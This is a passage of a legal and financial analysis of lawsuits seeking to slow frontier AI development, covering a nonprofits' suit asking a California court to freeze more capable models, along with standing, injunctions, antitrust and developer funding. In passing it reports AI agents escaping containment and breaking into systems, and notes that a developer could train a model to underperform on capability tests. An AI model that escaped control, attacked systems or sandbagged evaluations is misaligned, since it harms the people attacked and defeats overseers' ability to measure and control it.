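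Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint that September in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). She ruled that Hunt lacked standing, and quoted an earlier judge who had told plaintiffs worried about AI that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". A threatened injury must be certainly impending, but Hunt's complaint said that AI "could" disrupt jobs or "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and she underlined such words throughout. The risks he described were the same for every resident, and his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI also would not have solved the problem, since other companies could have kept offering comparable systems in Hawaii.

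In 2008, the same federal court had dismissed a suit over fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held that speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.

Otake let Hunt try again. He filed a new complaint and asked again for an order, and Otake told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI repeated that the harms lay in the future and that an order against one company would not prevent them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). No order keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii has been reported since.

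The nonprofits have a better case than Hunt in three ways: they sued in a state court, named five companies, and can point to actual break-ins. But they want to restrict research, whereas Hunt wanted to restrict sales in a state of about 1.4 million people.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to demand money from small businesses over trivial violations, and California's voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice. The four groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the immediate harms of AI, according to the National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*.

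California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss as grounds for standing in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The association said that Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of punishing doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff spent more than 200 hours investigating the policy and advising members. The court held that an organization has standing if it spends resources to counter a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had. Money spent preparing or pursuing the lawsuit does not count.

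Public Citizen, which has campaigned on consumer issues since 1971, should find it easiest to show that AI diverted its staff from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so the companies will say it spent its money as planned. The claim can go ahead even if only one group qualifies.

However, the groups' loss does not match the order they want. They spent money on harm from existing models, such as chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and a freeze would leave those models on the market. They will have to persuade the judge that the harm they responded to and the models they fear come from the same practice of releasing ever more capable systems without being able to control them. They must also connect some of their spending to each of the five companies, which could be difficult if a company's agents have not been caught attacking anyone.

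By suing in state court, the nonprofits avoid a stricter federal rule on standing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing." Federal judges in California are also skeptical of predicted harm from AI. In July 2026 one of them dismissed privacy claims over what Google's Gemini "could have" learned from users' messages. Inside Class Actions summarizes the ruling as requiring plaintiffs to allege what an AI tool actually did. If the companies moved the nonprofits' case to federal court and the judge there found no standing, the judge would have to send it back to state court.

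### Harm that has not happened yet

The UCL lets courts issue orders against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the groups can seek one before a disaster happens. Courts have occasionally closed a dangerous business before anything went wrong. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to shut a chemical waste site and dig up what it had buried, although state and federal regulators had approved the site. The village's experts had explained how the chemicals could leak or explode.

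The groups can give a similar explanation for a cyberattack by an escaped agent, because one has already happened, but nobody can describe the steps from the next model to human extinction in the same detail. The groups could reply that the size of the harm makes up for the uncertainty. If the chance of killing everyone were only one in a thousand, the expected toll would still be about eight million lives. Judges consider a harm's severity as well as its likelihood, but they usually want some evidence for the probability. The estimates for AI are personal judgments that vary enormously.

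To get an order before trial, the groups would have to satisfy California's test for preliminary injunctions. The judge weighs their chance of success and the harm to each side on a sliding scale, similar to the one Justice Ginsburg defended in *Winter*. This test is more favorable to the groups than the federal one, but the judge counts only the harm expected before trial. The groups also cannot use the presumption of public harm that helps the state in its own suit.

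A freeze would be less disruptive than a shutdown because customers could keep using current models, which favors the nonprofits. But California courts, like federal courts, require private plaintiffs to post security for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic could use much of its computing power to serve customers during a freeze, but the nonprofits could not guarantee even a small fraction of its monthly computing bill. They would not need to post security for a permanent order after trial.

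### A matter for the legislature?

OpenAI told Otake that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. The case failed on standing, so she did not decide the point. Hunt answered in his article that neither Congress nor the president had done anything, and that he was not comfortable leaving the decision to them. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, says the groups are asking the court only to apply existing law.

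California judges have their own version of the political question doctrine, called abstention. They can decline a UCL case that would require them to set complex economic policy or supervise a burdensome order. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused to enforce minimum nursing hours for patients in a group of nursing homes, partly because a state agency already regulated the homes. Measuring AI models' capabilities is much harder than counting nursing hours. Still, other California courts have declined to abstain where a statute set a clear standard. No state agency licenses frontier models, so nobody else could hear the complaint if the judge abstained.

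The companies will probably point to SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI safety law. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get permission to train a model. The companies can argue that the legislature considered the danger and chose disclosure. The groups can cite the same law as proof that California has a policy of safe development. They can also argue that a statute prevents a UCL claim only if it clearly permits the conduct or bars the suit, and SB 53 does not expressly permit anyone to build a model they cannot control. The legislature also passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so the legislature's own preference is less clear than the companies might suggest.

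I think the disclosure argument is the companies' strongest on this point.

 A judge who is reluctant to take on the case could adopt it without having to say anything about how dangerous AI is.

### Models and code as speech

A freeze would also raise a free speech defense, an argument one of Musk's companies has already made. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law forced developers to build the state's views into their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). Two of the nonprofits, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, have opposed xAI in a separate dispute over disclosing training data. They joined a coalition led by the legal nonprofit LASST, which argued that the First Amendment has never stopped basic transparency rules in other industries.

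California's Supreme Court has held that computer code is speech, but that courts can sometimes restrict it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), it allowed an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, provided the program revealed a trade secret. Because the order targeted the secret rather than anyone's opinions, it only had to avoid burdening more speech than necessary. The nonprofits can argue that a freeze doesn't target opinions either, since it would apply regardless of a model's output. They can also argue that training is a calculation inside a data center and involves nobody's opinion. Dinçer (2025), whose organization helped bring the *Garcia* suit, interprets the ruling in that case similarly in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*.

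A freeze is vulnerable to the requirement that an order burden no more speech than necessary, because it would stop a model that was better only at teaching French as well as one that was better at designing viruses. An order limited to containment or dangerous abilities would be easier to defend.

At least one judge has restricted speech out of fear of catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

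### Writing and policing the order

Courts can supervise complicated institutions for years. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce its prison population to 137.5 percent of what the prisons were designed to hold, and anyone could check compliance by counting prisoners.

There is no comparable number for a model's capability. A new model may be better at programming and worse at writing, and the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. Developers often cannot tell how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a company could break the order by accident. Fixing a security flaw might also make the model better at other tasks, so a strict freeze could block a safety improvement.

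The judge could instead limit the computing power used in training. SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, and meters can record the total. But developers keep getting better results from the same amount of computing, so a cap would slow progress without freezing it. Giving each model a fixed set of tests would measure ability more directly, but a company could train a model to do badly on them.

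The judge would also need to decide whether "current" includes models that a company has already trained but not released, because that would determine whether the company could release them. Each company would have a different limit, based on its own best model, so companies that were behind when the freeze began would have to stay behind.

The order on AI-directed research is easier to turn into rules. A judge could require the company to have a named employee approve every large training run and to keep logs of what its agents did. But an engineer might still approve fifty experiments in a minute without reading them. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a similar order, but theirs would allow self-improving models that OpenAI can ensure are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times. Verifying that alignment would be far harder than checking who approved a training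 run.

One order against OpenAI shows the kind the San Francisco court finds manageable. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep a man's account locked until a May 6 hearing because his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account and could prove compliance by checking its status.

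### Developers the order would not bind

Four of the five defendants have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a California judge has much firmer authority over their research than a Florida judge does. An order would also bind their employees and anyone who knowingly helped them evade it, so Google could not simply move a project to its DeepMind offices in London.

The freeze would not bind Alibaba, Moonshot or other Chinese developers, or American companies that are not defendants. If the best of these were six months behind, a six-month freeze would let them catch up with the defendants, and a longer one would let them move ahead. The nonprofits can answer that followers depend partly on the leaders, because they train on the outputs of stronger models and copy published methods. A freeze might therefore also slow companies it does not cover, though probably less than it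 slows the defendants.

The existence of other developers helped defeat standing in Hunt's case. In a California court, it is more likely to matter when the judge compares the harms. The federal government would probably stress it too. The Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to China. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, although the department argued equal protection rather than free speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

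### If a judge granted the freeze

The most useful precedent on timing is another UCL case from San Francisco Superior Court. On August 10, 2020, in a suit by the state and three cities, a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their California drivers as independent contractors. The judge suspended the order for ten days. Both companies said they would have to shut down in California, and on the last day an appeals court extended the suspension. The appeals court upheld the order on October 22, but it never took effect because twelve days later voters approved a ballot measure, funded by the companies, that exempted them.

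A freeze could easily go the same way. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that compels someone to act, but usually not one that forbids something, so the AI companies would have to ask for a suspension. An appeals court would have good reason to grant it, given how new the legal questions are and how much the companies spend each day, and the freeze would then not delay development.

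If the appeals court refused, and then took as long as it did with Uber, the freeze would last about ten weeks before the first appellate ruling. The companies could spend that time building data centers, collecting data, and running small experiments, and could start training as soon as the order ended, so they would lose less than ten weeks of progress. A permanent order that survived every appeal could hold the five companies back for years, but it would come only after a trial, and by then the models it froze would be much more capable than those of November 2026.

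A partial win is more likely than either. A judge persuaded by the break-ins could require secure test environments and human approval of AI-directed research. Those terms would raise costs and might slow some work, but the companies could keep building more capable models.

### Faster brakes in 2026

The federal government and Anthropic both acted faster in 2026 than a court is likely to. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including the newly launched Mythos 5, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after talks with the company, and Anthropic restored the models the next day, at first limiting Mythos to a set of US organizations, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter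 June 2026* (2026).

On November 30, 18 days after the nonprofits sued, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and there is no public evidence that the lawsuit did.

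| | Commerce Department's order | Anthropic's delay | Requested freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Federal officials | The company | A state judge |
| What stops | Access to two finished models | Pretraining of one model | Development and release of more capable models |
| Companies covered | One | One | Five |
| Length | 19 days | At least six weeks | No fixed end |

The government could act without first proving anything to a judge, which critics consider a serious fault. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* says that officials now choose which models companies may release, without legislation and with almost no public information about the process. A judge would have to hear both sides and give reasons. But the government's June order concerned access to finished models, and nothing suggests that it stopped Anthropic from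 training new ones.

Anthropic's delay did affect training, but its effect on the technology is probably small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors did not have to stop. A six-week freeze on all five companies should postpone those capabilities considerably longer, because none of the five could move ahead while the others waited. The postponement would probably still be less than six weeks, since research would continue and developers elsewhere could keep training.

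The delay may also help both sides in court. Anthropic can argue that it slows down when safety requires it, without a court order. The nonprofits can reply that Anthropic cannot easily claim a short pause would cause it irreparable harm, because it has just postponed its next model by six weeks.

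## Lawsuits and the money behind frontier models

A court could also slow frontier development by making it harder for developers to raise the outside capital they depend on. In an antitrust case over Google's search engine, the government asked a judge to make Google, a major investor in Anthropic, sell its stake, even though Anthropic was not a party to the case.

### The proposal to make Google sell its AI investments

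The Justice Department sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through exclusive deals that made Google the default on phones and browsers. That November the department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, and make no new investments in them. According to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025), the department reasoned that AI companies might become competitors in search, so investing in them could help Google protect its monopoly.

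By then, Google had invested $3 billion in Anthropic for about 10 percent of the company, according to GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI*. In February 2025, Anthropic told the court that forcing Google to sell its stake quickly could lower Anthropic's market value and make it harder for the company to raise capital, as MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* reported. Anthropic also argued that OpenAI and Microsoft would benefit.

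A forced sale would not have taken the $3 billion back from Anthropic, because Google would have sold its shares to another investor. Anthropic's worry about the price was reasonable, since new investors could have pointed to a cheap sale when negotiating the next round. But the ban on future investments would probably have hurt Anthropic more, because it would have removed one of the few investors able to supply billions of dollars at a time.

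The department dropped its proposal for the forced sale on March 7, 2025. In its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (US Department of Justice, 2025), it cited evidence from discovery that a ban could cause "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It asked instead for advance notice of Google's AI deals. Mintz attributes the retreat partly to the Trump administration's lighter approach to AI. However, the department still wanted Google to sell Chrome.

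Anthropic opposed the notice requirement too. Mehta refused its request to take part in the remedies phase (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). In May, Anthropic and two industry groups argued in a brief that notice would be a "significant disincentive" to invest in smaller AI companies, and that without such investment only the largest technology companies would remain at the frontier (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). Paperwork and a review seem unlikely to have deterred Google from an investment this profitable, since its stake was worth more than $100 billion by November 2026.

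### What Mehta ordered in September 2025

Mehta did not make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying for default placement as long as the contracts were not exclusive. He also rejected the requirement that Google tell the government before funding AI companies. According to ITIF's *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025), he did so because the possibility that a practice "could" harm competition later was not enough.

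Generative AI affected the ruling in two ways. Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots, so he ordered it to share some search data with "qualified competitors", which Constellation Research takes to include OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. But he also saw the new companies as a reason for restraint. He noted that the industry was attracting hundreds of billions of dollars in capital, and thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. In this case, AI companies' funding seems to have influenced the court more than the reverse.

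Critics think Mehta overestimated those companies. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* points out that none of them has nearly as many customers as Google, and that Google can put AI into every product it owns. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, adds that Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini into its assistant Siri shortly after Mehta issued the final judgment in December 2025.

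The remedies took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to hand over any data because a technical committee was still working out the terms. Google has appealed, asking the court to overturn the whole ruling and, in any event, to exclude AI companies from the data sharing (MacRumors, 2026, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*). The government has asked the appeals court to consider banning the default payments (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Both sides requested a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

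A stricter ruling on search could still affect AI funding, because Google pays for Gemini largely out of its advertising profits. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, rose more than 6 percent in after-hours trading following the 2025 decision, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. For a company worth about $2.5 trillion, that was a gain of roughly $150 billion, or 100 times the *Bartz* settlement. Most of the gain probably reflected relief about Chrome and the default payments, since the government had dropped its demand for a forced sale of AI stakes six months earlier.

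### OpenAI's funding while Musk's suit was pending

Musk's suit threatened OpenAI's funding more directly because some investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring he was trying to stop. The table shows the company's main funding rounds after he sued in August 2024.

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Litigation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Musk had sued two months earlier |
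| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | The judge had just refused an injunction |
| February–March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Trial was due that spring |
| November 2026 | $15 billion by November 12 | $1.25 trillion | Musk had lost at trial, and ten states were suing |

Investors in the 2024 round could reportedly demand their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The March 2025 round, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI finished restructuring about two months before that deadline.

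These conditions are the best evidence that legal risk changed the terms on which a frontier developer raised money. An injunction lasting from March to December 2025 could have cost OpenAI $20 billion even if Musk had later lost at trial. But OpenAI also had to satisfy two attorneys general and reach an agreement with Microsoft. Investors wanted the profit caps removed, so they might have set the same deadline even if nobody had sued.

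The investors have also changed. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in early 2026, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power or chips, so they gain when OpenAI spends more on computing. The size of OpenAI's computing bills explains their role as investors better than any lawsuit does.

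In the fall of 2026 OpenAI had to lower its hopes of raising at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the change to a fall in AI shares, doubts about infrastructure spending, and fear that the midterm elections would make data centers harder to build. The article does not mention the state suits, although eight states had sued on the same day in October. The round reached $15 billion within a week of its first closing, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

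### The delay of OpenAI's share offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in mid-2026 and then put it off, probably until 2027. Within days of the filing, 42 state attorneys general began investigating the company's handling of user safety, data and children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In July, Scott (2026, *Apple IP Lawsuit Against OpenAI (OPAI.PVT) Could Push Highly Anticipated IPO*) suggested that Apple's intellectual property suit might also delay the offering.

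In early May, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, already favored waiting until 2027 to go public because the company had missed growth targets and committed $600 billion to infrastructure, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027* (2026). The idea of a delay therefore can't have come from the investigation or the Apple suit. After SpaceX's shares dropped sharply in June, OpenAI's bankers gave it a choice between listing in 2026 at a lower price and waiting for a $1 trillion valuation. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027* reported that Altman called a lower valuation a "nonstarter".

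Legal trouble may still have made waiting more attractive, because a company selling shares to the public must disclose serious investigations and lawsuits to buyers. OpenAI's filing remains confidential, so outsiders cannot see how the company assesses those it faces.

### Anthropic's funding around the book settlement

Anthropic was raising money when the authors' class action against it became most dangerous. Judge Alsup certified the class in July 2025, one day after news broke that the company was seeking a valuation above $100 billion. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* quotes the law professor Ed Lee, who saw at least the potential for "business-ending liability".

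Lee also described a problem Anthropic would have faced before any appeal was over. A defendant that wants to delay payment while it appeals normally has to post a bond for the full amount. The issuer usually wants collateral of equal value, plus a fee of 1 to 2 percent a year. If a jury had awarded $7.2 billion, or about $15,000 per book, the fee would have been $72 million to $144 million a year, which Anthropic could have paid. But the collateral would have equaled 42 percent of all the money it had raised, much of which had come as cloud computing credits.

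Anthropic signed the outline of a settlement in August and announced a $13 billion funding round at the start of September, a few days before the settlement's size, $1.5 billion, became public. The round valued the company at $183 billion, about three times its March valuation, and the investors included Fidelity, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2025). A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government noted that the settlement was less than 1 percent of the company's valuation. Because a company cannot spend its valuation, a better measure of the burden is the settlement's share of the cash Anthropic had just raised, which was more than a tenth.

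Investors may have been willing to wait out the litigation, or the settlement may have reassured them enough to close the deal. The timing fits the second explanation slightly better, but nobody involved has said publicly that the round depended on the settlement.

Later suits did not noticeably restrict Anthropic's funding. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion while music publishers were seeking more than $3 billion from it (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*). By the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The $1.2 billion it still owed on the book settlement was less than 1 percent of that.

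### What Anthropic told investors, and how they responded

Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page October 2026 prospectus covers risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that people harmed by its models could sue and that it might not have enough insurance. It also described pending suits by music publishers, authors who left the settlement, Canadian news publishers and Reddit. The filing gives no total for what these suits could cost, NDTV Profit reports. In September, a judge had narrowed Reddit's suit over the use of Reddit's data to contract, interference and unfair competition claims.

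Companies going public commonly disclose many risks, the IPO expert Jay Ritter told CBS News, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

The offering is a better test. Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on November 10. Two days later the four nonprofits asked a court to freeze development of more capable models. On November 18 Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, up from a planned 825 million shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed 17 percent higher the next day.

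A freeze would have badly damaged Anthropic's plans, so buyers must have thought one very unlikely. Researchers usually measure the effect of a legal event by comparing a company's share price with the wider market before and after the event. They could not do this for the copyright rulings of 2025, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. Anthropic's IPO is close to such a test, but demand for its shares may have risen for other reasons that week.

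Other news did affect the price investors were willing to pay. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* describes how estimates of Anthropic's value fell from up to $2 trillion in early October to about $1.5 trillion after the company briefed investors on its finances. They fell again, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, after the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4 percent on November 5, just after the midterm elections. Investors seem to have worried more about growth, and about what a new Congress and local governments might do, than about the courts.

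### Suits by shareholders

Going public also exposes Anthropic to a new kind of lawsuit. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated or omitted an important fact, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The damages are roughly how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. If Anthropic's shares fell to $63 and every buyer in the offering had a valid claim, the company could owe $19.6 billion, about 13 times the book settlement.

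That figure is an upper limit. Anthropic would owe less if it proved that something else, such as a general drop in technology shares, had caused the fall. A 2023 Supreme Court decision also requires buyers to show that their shares came from the offering. That is difficult for people who bought on the exchange, because Anthropic's employees could sell some of their existing shares there from the first day.

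Shareholder suits could nevertheless give a developer a stronger financial reason to prevent accidents. A person who fears the next AI model usually lacks standing to sue, but a shareholder who lost money when an accident became public has an ordinary financial injury. The shareholder would still have to prove that the company misled investors, which might be difficult if it had given them 93 pages of warnings.

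### Insurance

Most companies insure against lawsuits, but frontier developers can insure only a small part of what they might owe. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. That would have covered a fifth of Anthropic's book settlement. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, and Anthropic was already using its own money for its settlement.

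Insurers are also writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary business policies while beginning to sell separate AI coverage. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this with the early years of insurance against hacking, when insurers first excluded the risk from general policies and then built a market for it. If AI insurance develops the same way, the gap in coverage may be temporary for routine claims such as copyright infringement, though probably not for a catastrophe.

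Without insurance, investors bear the risk. A fund that owns a small part of OpenAI can accept that because it has many other investments. A start-up has more to lose from the new exclusions. Without the coverage that paid for Ross Intelligence's defense, a similar company might have to accept whatever settlement a larger competitor offered.

### Payouts compared with capital spending

Among large payouts in suits against AI developers, only the amount of the *Bartz* settlement, $1.5 billion, is public. The amounts in the Character.AI case and the music settlements are confidential. The table compares the $1.5 billion with what developers and their backers raise and spend.

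| Sum | Size | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Over $600 billion | Under 0.25 percent |
| OpenAI's round of early 2026 | $122 billion | 1.2 percent |
| Anthropic's IPO and a private share sale, November 2026 | $107.3 billion | 1.4 percent |
| Anthropic's purchases and leases due within 12 months | $69.8 billion | 2.1 percent |
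| Anthropic's round of September 2025 | $13 billion | 11.5 percent |

The four large companies spend more than $1.5 billion a day. Meta's settlement with the states over social media would add at most $1.7 billion a year, and it does not concern AI models.

Google and Microsoft are also among the seven technology companies that privately bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They are unlikely to stop funding a customer over a legal bill of this size. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it on computing. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that $111 billion of Anthropic's spending will go to Google's cloud business.

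### Are legal costs too small to matter?

So far, lawsuits have cost the largest developers too little to affect how many models they can train. Their valuations rose while the suits against them multiplied, and the setbacks of late 2026 had other causes.

However, past payouts may be a poor guide to future ones, especially for OpenAI. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it must keep raising money to maintain its current operations. If it had to pay The New York Times the minimum rate for every article and Oregon the full $2 billion the state wants, the total would be about $6.5 billion, or 43 percent of what it had raised by November 12. OpenAI could probably find the money, but it might have to sell shares at a lower price or postpone some computing contracts. Anthropic has far more cash than it needs for its current operations and could pay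 the same amount without raising more.

The timing of a suit can matter more than its size. Musk never won any money, but his case could have cost OpenAI $20 billion if it had delayed the restructuring by a few more months. Anthropic might have found it harder to close its 2025 funding round with a December trial approaching and no settlement. OpenAI faced a deadline and Anthropic had a pending deal, so the danger passed once OpenAI had restructured and Anthropic had settled.

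Smaller companies are less able to wait for a ruling. A start-up without insurance may run out of money before a court decides whether it did anything wrong, unless it is growing as fast as Suno.
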